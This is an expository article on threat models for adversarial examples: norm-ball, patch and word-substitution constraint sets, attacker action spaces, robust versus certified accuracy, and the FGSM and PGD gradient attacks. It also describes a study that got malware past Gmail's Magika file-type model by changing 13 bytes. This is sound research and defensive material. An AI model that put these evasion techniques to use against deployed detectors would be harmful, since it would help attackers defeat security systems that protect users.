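# Threat Models for Adversarial Examples: Norm Balls, Patches and Word Substitutions

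## What a constraint set is and what it says about the attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or altered to make a machine learning model err. The model might name the object in a photograph or separate spam from ordinary email. People study such inputs partly for security, since spammers and malware authors gain from a filter's mistakes, and partly to learn how badly a model can fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A deliberate search is much more likely to find the failure.

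Researchers use "adversarial example" in a broad and a narrow sense. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the broad sense, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, such as a spam image composed from scratch to get past a filter. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an input made by slightly changing one that the model had handled correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrow sense, and introduces the idea with a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy that the network labels as something else.

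Both senses go back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong label of their choosing. In one series, the network labelled unrelated pictures as ostriches after they were altered. The average change per pixel, over 64 examples, was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Size alone does not explain the effect. When random noise made handwritten digits hard for people to read, a network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly after changes roughly sixteen times smaller that were computed for that particular network. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, though the share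 ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

The other origin is in computer security. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2017 copy of a 2013 paper, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Their attack followed the gradient, the direction of change in the input that moves the model's score fastest. It could only add keywords, because removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file. With five to ten additions, malicious files almost always got past a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey, credits this procedure as the first to show that learning algorithms are vulnerable to attacks by optimization, before the results on deep networks.

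Szegedy and colleagues limited the attacker because they wanted a change that nobody could see. Biggio and colleagues wanted a file that still worked as malware, and they counted changes because each change takes the attacker effort.

### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of any defence because, they argue, a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits could, for instance, flip bits in the model's stored parameters, and no classifier survives that. Threat models also matter when comparing results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that success rates from different threat models do not measure the same risk.

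The attacker's goal may be untargeted or targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C(x) is the label the classifier gives to input x, and y is the correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered input x′ gets any wrong label, C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a wrong label the attacker picked beforehand. Malware authors care about only one kind of error, in which the classifier labels a malicious program harmless.

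Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, to black-box, where she can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box for partial knowledge and no-box for no access, and it describes white-box as the most common test because it permits the strongest attacks. An older reason comes from cryptographers, who have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works because a design rarely stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to classifiers. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not true.

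The remaining part of the threat model is what the attacker may change. The attacker may be limited to invisible alterations, free to submit any input, or somewhere in between. Measuring robustness requires defining this part mathematically.

### The constraint set and the robust objective

For each original input x, the constraint set S(x) contains all the inputs that the attacker may submit in its place. The formula in general use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

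$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer to x′ departs from the correct label y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The maximum over x′ ∈ S(x) picks the input that hurts the model most among those the attacker may submit. The symbol 𝔼 takes the average of these worst losses over pairs of inputs and labels from the distribution 𝒟, which in practice means over a set of examples. Finally, the minimum over θ asks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible. Adversarial training is an attempt to find them: it trains the model on the worst inputs that an attack can find. (Mądry and colleagues write the set as a collection S of changes δ and the altered input as x + δ, so S(x) here is their S shifted to x.)

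Suppose that L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then the inner maximum is 1 whenever S(x) contains an input that the model gets wrong. The average is the worst-case error, and one minus that error is the worst-case accuracy, the share of originals x for which the model is right on every input in S(x). This average is over originals drawn from ordinary data. The attacker chooses the worst x′ for each x but does not choose x itself, so a good score does not rule out complete failure on a particular original.

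S(x) specifies what the attacker may submit, but not how she searches for it. For example, *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) permits any change to an image that keeps each pixel within its own cap, keeps the average absolute change at or below 4/255, and leaves all pixel values between 0 and 1. The method also includes a rule for allocating the allowed change to the pixels that most affect the model's output. That rule is part of the search, so a different attacker could ignore it and still stay within the same limits.

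Much of the research on robustness uses one of three kinds of set:

- A norm ball contains every input whose difference from x, measured by a formula for the size of a change called an L_p norm, is at most a fixed budget ε, as when every pixel of a holiday photo may become slightly lighter or darker.
- A patch set contains every image that differs from x only inside one region of fixed size, where the pixels may take any value, as when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign.
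- A substitution set contains every text that results from x by swapping words for others on a list allowed for each position, as when "film" becomes "movie" in a review.

### Bounds from attacks and proofs

Enlarging the set can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged. If S(x) lies inside a larger set, an attacker with the larger set can still submit everything in S(x), so her maximum is at least as high. Gilmer and colleagues use this fact to check published results. When a paper reports better robustness against the attacker with the larger set, which they call hardness inversion, the attack probably got stuck before it found the worst input. In the PDF experiments, more malicious files evade detection as the number of permitted additions rises from 0 to 50, as expected.

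The check is needed because researchers usually can't compute the maximum. S(x) contains too many inputs to try one by one, and gradient searches can stop before they reach the worst one. Researchers have two kinds of partial evidence instead.

Suppose an attack searches the constraint sets S(x) around ten test images and finds a misclassified input in four of them. The model is then correct throughout S(x) for at most six images. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack, is 60%, which is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If a mathematical proof shows that the model classifies every input in S(x) correctly for five of the images, its certified accuracy is 50%, which is a lower bound. Neither the attack nor the proof settles the remaining image, so worst-case accuracy is either 50% or 60%. Determining which requires a better attack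 or a better proof.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) closed such a gap completely for a model that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.1. A strong gradient attack caused errors on 4.11% of the test images, so worst-case accuracy was at most 95.89%. An earlier proof method could not guarantee correct answers on 5.82% of the images, which gave a lower bound of 94.18%. The paper's solver determined whether an attack could succeed on each image and found an exact error of 4.38%, or a worst-case accuracy of 95.62%.

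The bounds are sometimes further apart. For another small digit network in the same study, the attack succeeded on 11.51% of images, while the earlier proof could not rule out an error as high as 34.77%. The new solver, working under a time limit, narrowed the range only to between 14.36% and 30.81%.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can also make that bound much looser than it looks. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tried stronger searches on defences that other groups had published. One of these, PixelDefend, had classified 75% of small colour photographs correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Under the stronger search, with the same constraint set, it classified fewer than 10% correctly. For an adversarially trained model, the new search barely lowered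 the original robust accuracy of 47%.

No later attack can overturn a sound proof. However, as Carlini and colleagues note, current proofs cover particular examples and establish nothing about other inputs.

### Two jobs for one set

A larger set makes a harder test, but a set that is too large makes the objective count correct answers as errors. The loss compares the model's answer for every x′ in the set with y, the correct label of x. If x were an image of a panda and S(x) contained all possible images, labeling an image of a cat "cat" would count as an error.

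A constraint set describes what the attacker can do, and it also stands in for the condition that the correct answer has not changed, which is called label preservation. Mądry and colleagues use their set S in both ways. They write that S "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary", and for images they choose it to capture perceptual similarity. The stand-in is needed because, under the broad definition of an adversarial example, somebody would have to look at every candidate and say what it shows. Uesato and colleagues explain that when the set is small enough to keep the label fixed, a computer can search for bad inputs without knowing the true label of each one.

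A set that limits the attacker's changes is not guaranteed to preserve the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and the new image still lay inside a set of a size that researchers commonly use. A model that answers "3" to it is wrong but scores as robust. They also tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, using images they had altered within that limit to change what people see. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images when a program had made the alterations, and on 12% when people had made them by hand. Because the images were selected for this purpose, these rates are little evidence of how common such images are in the set. They do show that the proof, though correct,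 had established the wrong property, since the model kept giving the original label after it had stopped being true.

A constraint set can also exclude things the attacker is able to do. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice the shift, and the content stays the same, but for most images it is a large change in any L_p norm and falls outside the ball. Their other example is an attacker who makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign by knocking the sign over, which requires no computation.

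The PDF attack used a separate constraint for each of the two jobs. A ban on removing content kept the malware working, and a cap on added keywords represented the attacker's effort, so Biggio and colleagues could raise the cap without making the file harmless. In the same paper, they also attacked images of digits, with a limit on the total change in grey level but no rule to protect the content. When the attack favoured images that resembled real 7s, the 3 they had started from became a mixture of a 3 and a 7. A pixel budget uses one number for both jobs, so every increase in ε gives the attacker more freedom and, past some point, also admits images that deserve a different label.

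## Describing the attacker before choosing a set

The safer order is to describe the attacker in ordinary words and then ask which inputs she could submit. A pixel budget is easy to write down, but choosing one first means looking for an attacker to fit it afterwards. Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should be able to name at least one real situation in which those rules would apply.

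### What the description should contain

A description of the attacker starts with her goal, stated as something she wants for its own sake, such as money or an audience. A wrong label is usually only a means to that goal. If she has an easier way to reach it without one, Gilmer and colleagues take this as a sign that studying wrong labels misses something important about that system's security. For the same reason, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a threat model should describe the attacker of the whole system, of which the model is one component.

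The next entry is what the attacker knows, and "black-box" is too vague to describe it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists more useful questions. Does the attacker know the model's task, the learning algorithm that produced it, or its parameters? Can she send trial inputs, and if so, does she see only the chosen label or the probabilities as well? The order of moves also matters. If the attacker commits to a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can train on the attacker's inputs and usually wins. An attacker who adapts to a finished model is much harder to stop.

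The next item in the description is the attacker's starting point. She may be given an input, choose one, or have none. How she can change the input needs a separate entry, because someone who can edit an image file has options that someone standing in front of a camera lacks. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker can write directly to the model's input features. *Physical AI* lists physical proximity and persistence among the ways attackers' capabilities differ.

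An attacker needs time and expertise, and risks getting caught. Researchers tend to measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, the trial inputs sent to the model, but that count can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. The third-placed team's method might have been better for a criminal in a hurry.

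Finally, the description should say who will see the altered input and whose side they are on, because these viewers largely determine how visible a change can be. A security guard works against the attacker, while the customers of a pirate broadcaster are happy to help. Social media users who come across a picture that someone posted to humiliate a former partner have no stake in the attack.

### Five action spaces

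Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by their action space, meaning the inputs they are able to supply. They distinguish five:

- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives an input drawn from ordinary data. A person who compares her version with the original must not be able to tell them apart.
- **Content-preserving change.** She again receives her starting input, but may alter it as visibly as she likes so long as the content survives. A photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
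- **Non-suspicious input.** She may submit anything that looks real to a human observer. Suppose a group of people banned from a building want to get one of their number past its face recognition cameras while guards patrol the entrance. Any disguise will do if it looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.
- **Content-constrained input.** She may submit anything that carries a required payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to run.
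- **Unconstrained input.** She may submit anything at all, like a thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face.

A small change in circumstances can move a case from one of these to another. Without the guards, the banned group could wear anything the cameras accept, so their action space would be unconstrained. Physical limits would still apply, since a person has to be able to wear the disguise.

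Only the indistinguishable and content-preserving attackers start from a given input. All three common kinds of constraint set are defined relative to an original input x, so they suit these two attackers better than the others.

### Three cases

The table describes three attackers. The boxing match and the stop sign come from Gilmer and colleagues, and the review is invented. Several entries on knowledge and cost are plausible guesses that someone defending a real system would have to check.

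| | Pirated boxing match | Sticker on a stop sign | Reworded review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid | Make self-driving cars miss a stop sign | Get an insult to a chef past a website's filter |
| Knowledge | Whether earlier streams survived | Perhaps a similar model, but not the car's own | Whether earlier drafts appeared |
| Starting point | The official broadcast | The sign at one junction, or any sign she likes | Her own rejected draft |
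| Means | Any edit to the video | Anything she can do to the sign or its surroundings | Any wording |
| Costs | Losing the stream in the middle of the match | Expertise, a trip to the junction, possible arrest | A few minutes per draft, possibly a banned account |
| People who see it | Viewers, who are on her side | Drivers and police, who may report it | Readers, who never see the first draft |

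The pirate makes content-preserving changes. Her viewers will put up with odd cropping or a wide border as long as they can enjoy the match. Real pirates do use such edits, and some film a television screen. None of the three common sets describes these changes. Cropping moves the whole picture, so the result is far outside any small norm ball and differs from the original in too many places for a patch set to cover. A norm ball around each frame contains edits the pirate could make, but she has no reason to limit herself to them.

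A patch set describes the sticker on the stop sign reasonably well, since it allows any change inside a limited area. It describes the attacker less well, because she could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another sign. Her action space is close to non-suspicious input if she worries that somebody will report the damage before the cars arrive, and nearly unconstrained if she doesn't.

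The substitution set fits its case best. The reviewer could type any of the word swaps it permits, and if the lists are good, the insult survives. But she could also reorder her sentences or misspell the rude words. Gilmer and colleagues mention spammers who misspelled words that filters associate with spam, and a list of synonyms would leave out such misspellings. The fit also depends on how attached she is to her draft. Research on spam has long distinguished spammers who need one particular message to arrive from those who will settle for any message. If any insult to the chef will do, the reviewer can write a new review from scratch, with no original in which to swap words.

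### The argument against the standard rules

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defences and found that well over fifty used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input from ordinary data and may change it by a limited amount, measured by an L_p norm. Many of these papers gave security as their motive and stressed that the changes were hard to see.

Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody could see, but did not find a compelling one. An inconspicuous change often helps, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone notices. But if she can't find an invisible change that works, she will try a visible one or start from a different input, and the standard rules forbid both.

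The stop sign was the most common motivating example in the papers, and it shows how the availability of easier attacks undermines the rules. To perturb a sign subtly, the attacker needs expertise in machine learning, and the result may not work on the model in the car. She can knock the sign over without that expertise, and a sign on the ground goes undetected in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so designers of self-driving cars must handle missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations would do little against this attacker. Carlini and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to norm balls, also doubt that many people have a financial reason to attack road signs.

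Another weak example is the proposal that drivers might perturb their licence plates to fool traffic cameras. A driver who wants to avoid fines can instead use a clear spray intended to overexpose the plate in photographs, which would also stop a human from reading the plate in the picture.

Because the starting point is random, an attacker can also change nothing and hope that the model gets the input wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. It works some of the time against every defence they surveyed, because all of them make mistakes on ordinary data. Many of the defences make more of these mistakes than an undefended model, so they are more vulnerable to this attack.

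Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this and said so within the paper. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He would choose between models by estimating how often the attacker will turn up. Suppose a defence loses c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones, and a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. If all errors are equally costly, the defence is worth having when its expected gain, pg, exceeds its expected loss, (1 − p)c. That means

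$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Goodfellow puts this threshold at about 7.1% for one defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. He warns that a better attack could change the answer. Attackers may also seek out the more vulnerable models, in which case p would not be the same for both.

### What a precise set can and cannot establish

Defenders of norm balls accept much of this criticism. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" and say it does not perfectly match real-world threats. They defend using it anyway because of what a precise set makes possible.

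A precise set permits a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues contrast their approach with defences against particular known attacks. If the worst loss over the whole set is small, no permitted change will fool the model, even one found by a method not yet invented. A promise to resist "realistic" attackers can't offer this guarantee because it doesn't specify which inputs it covers.

An agreed set also helps with measurement, because two groups can test two defences on the same terms and a computer can mark the results. Goodfellow regards this automatic marking as the purpose of norm balls. He therefore thinks the budget should be as large as possible without changing the correct answer, whether or not people can see the change. He compares the norm ball to the fruit fly, a convenient organism for basic research.

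The argument from failure bears most directly on security. Enlarging a set never raises worst-case accuracy, so a model that fails against tiny changes also fails against any attacker who can make those changes and more. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness in a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They add that the problem remains largely unsolved after more than a decade, even though the goal is clear and the scoring simple. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on this problem, there is little hope for broader and vaguer ones.

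This argument is sound whenever the small set lies inside the real attacker's set. The pirate meets this condition because she controls the video file, and a tiny change to each pixel leaves the match watchable. A norm-ball failure in the copyright filter is therefore a real weakness, provided she knows enough to find the change. The person with the stop sign can't set each pixel that reaches the car's camera, so a norm-ball failure there is a reason for concern, but doesn't prove that she can cause the same error from the roadside. Carlini and colleagues write that failure in the ball "almost certainly" implies failure under more realistic threat models, but this may not hold for the stop sign.

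Success within the norm ball supports much weaker conclusions. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would solve the norm-ball problem and also work elsewhere. By 2018 he was reporting the disappointing result that the best defences came from optimizing the norm-ball score directly and did not generalize beyond the ball. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the handwritten-digit model of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the strongest against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, by drawing a single line across a digit at a random angle. The attack needed a median of six queries to find an error and used no knowledge of the model's parameters.

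A better norm-ball score also doesn't show whether attacks have become harder. The pirate can still crop her video as easily as before. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should state whether they aim to secure a real system or to advance scientific understanding, and that readers should judge them accordingly. The scientific aim is a good justification for using norm balls. For security, someone still has to show that the attacker's easiest options lie inside the set.

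### What attackers of deployed systems do

Whether real attackers search for small, optimized changes is partly an empirical question. Apruzzese and colleagues went through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector's output had been uncertain for roughly 9,000 phishing samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers found decades-old tricks in a small subset of the remainder.

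This evidence has gaps. A victim may never notice a successful attack, let alone report it to a database. The phishing samples were also pages the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would not have included a page it confidently classified as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients by saying they "cannot prove it (yet)".

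They also give a reason why computing gradients might not help an attacker. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The system's response draws on several layers and isn't instant, so a spammer who sees a post disappear has little idea which component caught it.

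More recent work mostly agrees. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect intruders in network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients for such an intrusion. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors for this claim, so it should not count as an independent search. It also says that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that very few actual adversaries have used gradient-based attacks to cause specific harm to a production system.

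Nasr and colleagues then showed a case where a computed attack would make sense. Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers fooled Magika in 90% of cases. Gmail could then send the file to a scanner for another type, and the team showed that malware could get through the whole pipeline this way. They had Gmail's permission and sent the files only to themselves, so the study does not measure how often criminals do this.

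The study suggests that attackers might use adversarial examples when they are easier than the alternatives. Hiding malware usually takes a lot of work, but here a standard attack on a public model offered an easier way to evade the scanner. Google has since deployed a defence from the same study. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker needs 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

The attacker can change more than 13 bytes, though. Malware authors already encrypt and repackage their files in many variations, and a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it runs. Nobody compares it with the original. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this attacker submits content-constrained input. Nasr and colleagues count bytes to get a rough measure of the attack's difficulty and to compare defences. This is a sensible use of a budget, as long as readers do not mistake it for a limit on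 the attacker.

### Attackers with no original

An attacker who writes a whole prompt for a chatbot has no original text from which to measure a distance, and the action space is unconstrained. There is also no label to preserve, because a developer's ban on instructions for making explosives applies to every prompt. An image classifier's correct answer, by contrast, depends on the image, so its constraint set has to keep that answer fixed.

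Rando and colleagues observe that researchers who study such attacks almost always allow any input. This is realistic, but it makes results harder to compare and makes it less clear what counts as an attack. For example, a request to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed may produce forbidden text without revealing a meaningful new weakness. Researchers could define a smaller problem, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues think well-defined problems of this kind would help the science. Such a limit would make defences easier to compare, but a real user could ignore it.

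## Norm balls for small changes spread over the whole input

A norm ball models an attacker who is given an input and can change every part of it slightly. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Subtracting the original image x from the altered image x′ gives the change δ, which is also a list of 3,072 numbers. A norm reduces δ to a single number, which must not exceed the budget ε.

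### Four ways to measure a change

Let δᵢ be the change to value i. Researchers use four measures:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

- **L0** counts the altered values and ignores how far each one moves. With a budget of 10, the attacker may pick any ten values and set them to whatever she likes. (Strictly speaking, L0 is not a norm, because doubling a change leaves its L0 size the same.)
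- **L1** adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it limits the total.
- **L2** is ordinary straight-line distance. Because of the squares, one large change costs more than several small ones with the same total. Engineers call the sum of squares the energy of a signal.
- **L∞** is the largest single change. Every value may move by up to ε, and moving one of them uses up none of the allowance for the others.

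The altered image must also be a real image, so each value has to stay between 0 and 1. The full constraint set is

$$S(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^d:\ \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\},$$

where d is the number of values. A pure white pixel can only get darker, for example, whatever the budget.

The choice of p matters more than it may seem to. The table measures two changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

| Measure | One value moves by 0.5 | All 3,072 values move by 8/255 |
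|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3,072 |
| L1 | 0.5 | 96.4 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| L∞ | 0.5 | 0.031 |

The two most common balls for CIFAR-10 are L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 0.5. Neither ball contains the other, so a model's accuracy in one sets no limit on its accuracy in the other. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the L2 ball but goes far outside the L∞ ball. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 reaches a corner of the L∞ ball, but the L2 size of that change is 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Within the L2 budget, an attacker could change every value by about 2.3/255, or 254 of them by the full 8/255.

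An L1 budget allows an even wider range of changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, use a budget of 4 for CIFAR-10, which is enough to turn four values from black to white or to move 127 values by 8/255. To test whether L1 attacks depend on large local changes, they capped how far each value could move and reran the attacks under both limits. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model, the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success was between 2/255 and 32/255. Against these models, the attacks barely needed the large changes that L1 permits. Results varied more for models with adversarial training, so no single cap would suit every test.

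### What the balls are meant to capture

Norm balls are usually meant to keep changes too small for people to notice. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* says researchers usually assume that an adversarial example looks the same as its original, so they allow only small changes. An L∞ limit of 8/255 partly serves this aim, because no value can move by more than about 3% of its range. But L_p distance measures perceptual similarity imperfectly, and Mądry and colleagues, who focused on L∞ balls, called better measures an important direction for research.

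Goodfellow's reason for using norm balls is that a computer can score the results if new images take their labels from nearby ones, which has little to do with how people see. For this purpose, a harmlessly altered image should be closer to its original than an image of something else is. He tested the four distance measures on handwritten digits from MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. For each measure, he found the closest pair of different digits and compared their distance with the distance between a 4 and a noisy copy of the same 4.

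| Measure | Closest pair of different digits | A 4 and its noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 63 | 784 |
| L1 | 19.9 | 116.0 |
| L2 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| L∞ | 0.76 | 0.3 |

Only L∞ puts the noisy 4 closer to the original than the 9 is. An L2 ball big enough to include the noisy 4 has a radius greater than the distance between some 4s and 9s. An L∞ ball of radius 0.3 includes the noisy 4 but is well short of the 9, at a distance of 0.76. Goodfellow attributes this to L∞ preventing the attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels, which is how one would erase a stroke or draw a new one.

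The comparison favours L∞ somewhat, because the noise changes every pixel by a limited amount, which makes the change small under L∞. Goodfellow acknowledges that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples and says he mainly wants to discourage L2. He also limits the argument to recognizing objects in images. For malware, he would look at code changes that preserve what the program does.

L∞ also became the default because it is convenient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow and two colleagues, argued for L∞ and supplied an attack that takes very little compute. Mądry and colleagues then built their training method around L∞. Of the 186 models with adversarial training on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this work, 166 are in L∞ categories.

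### Choosing p and ε

The choice of p should depend on how the attacker can distribute her changes. L∞ makes sense if she can edit the whole file and wants no part of it to stand out. L0 or L1 makes more sense if each additional value she alters makes the attack harder, as in the attack on PDF files where the size of a change was the number of keywords added.

The choice of ε depends on which of the two reasons for using the ball applies. If the change has to be invisible, ε should be small. If the aim is automatic marking, ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct labels. If a paper gives one reason but chooses ε based on the other, its results won't measure what was intended.

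Some budgets are too large for either purpose. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can do well against this attacker, because with ten equally common classes, any single label for the grey image is wrong for nine originals out of ten. Goodfellow's table suggests a lower ceiling for MNIST. The closest 4 and 9 in it are 0.76 apart in L∞, so the image halfway between them is 0.38 from both. With any ε above 0.38, the balls around them overlap, and a classifier would have to give the same image two different labels to satisfy the objective. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is below both ceilings, though an image's original label can stop being correct well before the image reaches the halfway point to another.

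The size of the image matters for L2 but not for L∞. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 8/255 at any image size. The L2 norm of the same change is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image, so an L2 budget chosen for small images is much stricter on large ones.

Most researchers use the same budget as earlier work so that they can compare results. For L∞, RobustBench has fixed it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These figures have not always been standard. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* lists several ImageNet defences built for 16/255 and one for CIFAR-10 built for only 2/255. Papers also use different units, so the same budget may appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031.

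Results at a single budget can mislead, even when everyone agrees on that budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* compared 16 models and found that which of two defences looked stronger could depend on the budget, so it recommends plotting accuracy against ε. One way to get such a curve is with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change to each image instead of the worst image within a fixed budget. Suppose the smallest changes it finds for five correctly classified images are 2/255, 5/255, 7/255, 9/255 and 12/255. Robust accuracy on the five is then 80% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero at 12/255. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, more simply repeats fixed-budget attacks on a grid of budgets, from 0.01 to 0.3 for L∞ and from 0.1 to 2.0 for L2.

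### Searching the ball

Once the ball is fixed, someone has to look for the worst image in it. The fast gradient sign method, the cheap attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step. It pretends that the loss is a straight line near x. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to value i, which the attacker gets by running the model once forwards and once backwards. Then

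$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The sum is largest if every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope: up where gᵢ is positive, and down where it is negative. That gives

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),$$

followed by a clip to keep the values between 0 and 1. The estimated increase in loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. This sum explains how tiny changes can have a large effect. If the average slope is only 0.01, moving 3,072 values by 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96.

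The other norms lead to different attacks under the same approximation. With L2, the best change follows the gradient, scaled to length ε, so input values with larger gradients change more. With L1, the best change is concentrated as much as possible in the value whose gradient is largest in magnitude. This is why L1 attacks tend to produce a few conspicuous dots, while L∞ attacks tend to produce a faint pattern over the whole picture.

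The straight-line assumption fails as the image moves away from x. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of around 63–69% on ImageNet for the one-step attack, with budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Increasing the budget sixteenfold changed the error rate little, which suggests that one long step failed to exploit most of the larger ball.

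The obvious remedy is to take several short steps and recompute the slopes after each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) calls this the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, usually adds a random starting point. (The name comes from minimizing a function. The attacker is climbing, but that is the same as descending on the negative loss.) In L∞, it works as follows:

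1. Start from a random image in the ball.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every value of the current image.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left its permitted range, return it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection onto S(x),

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

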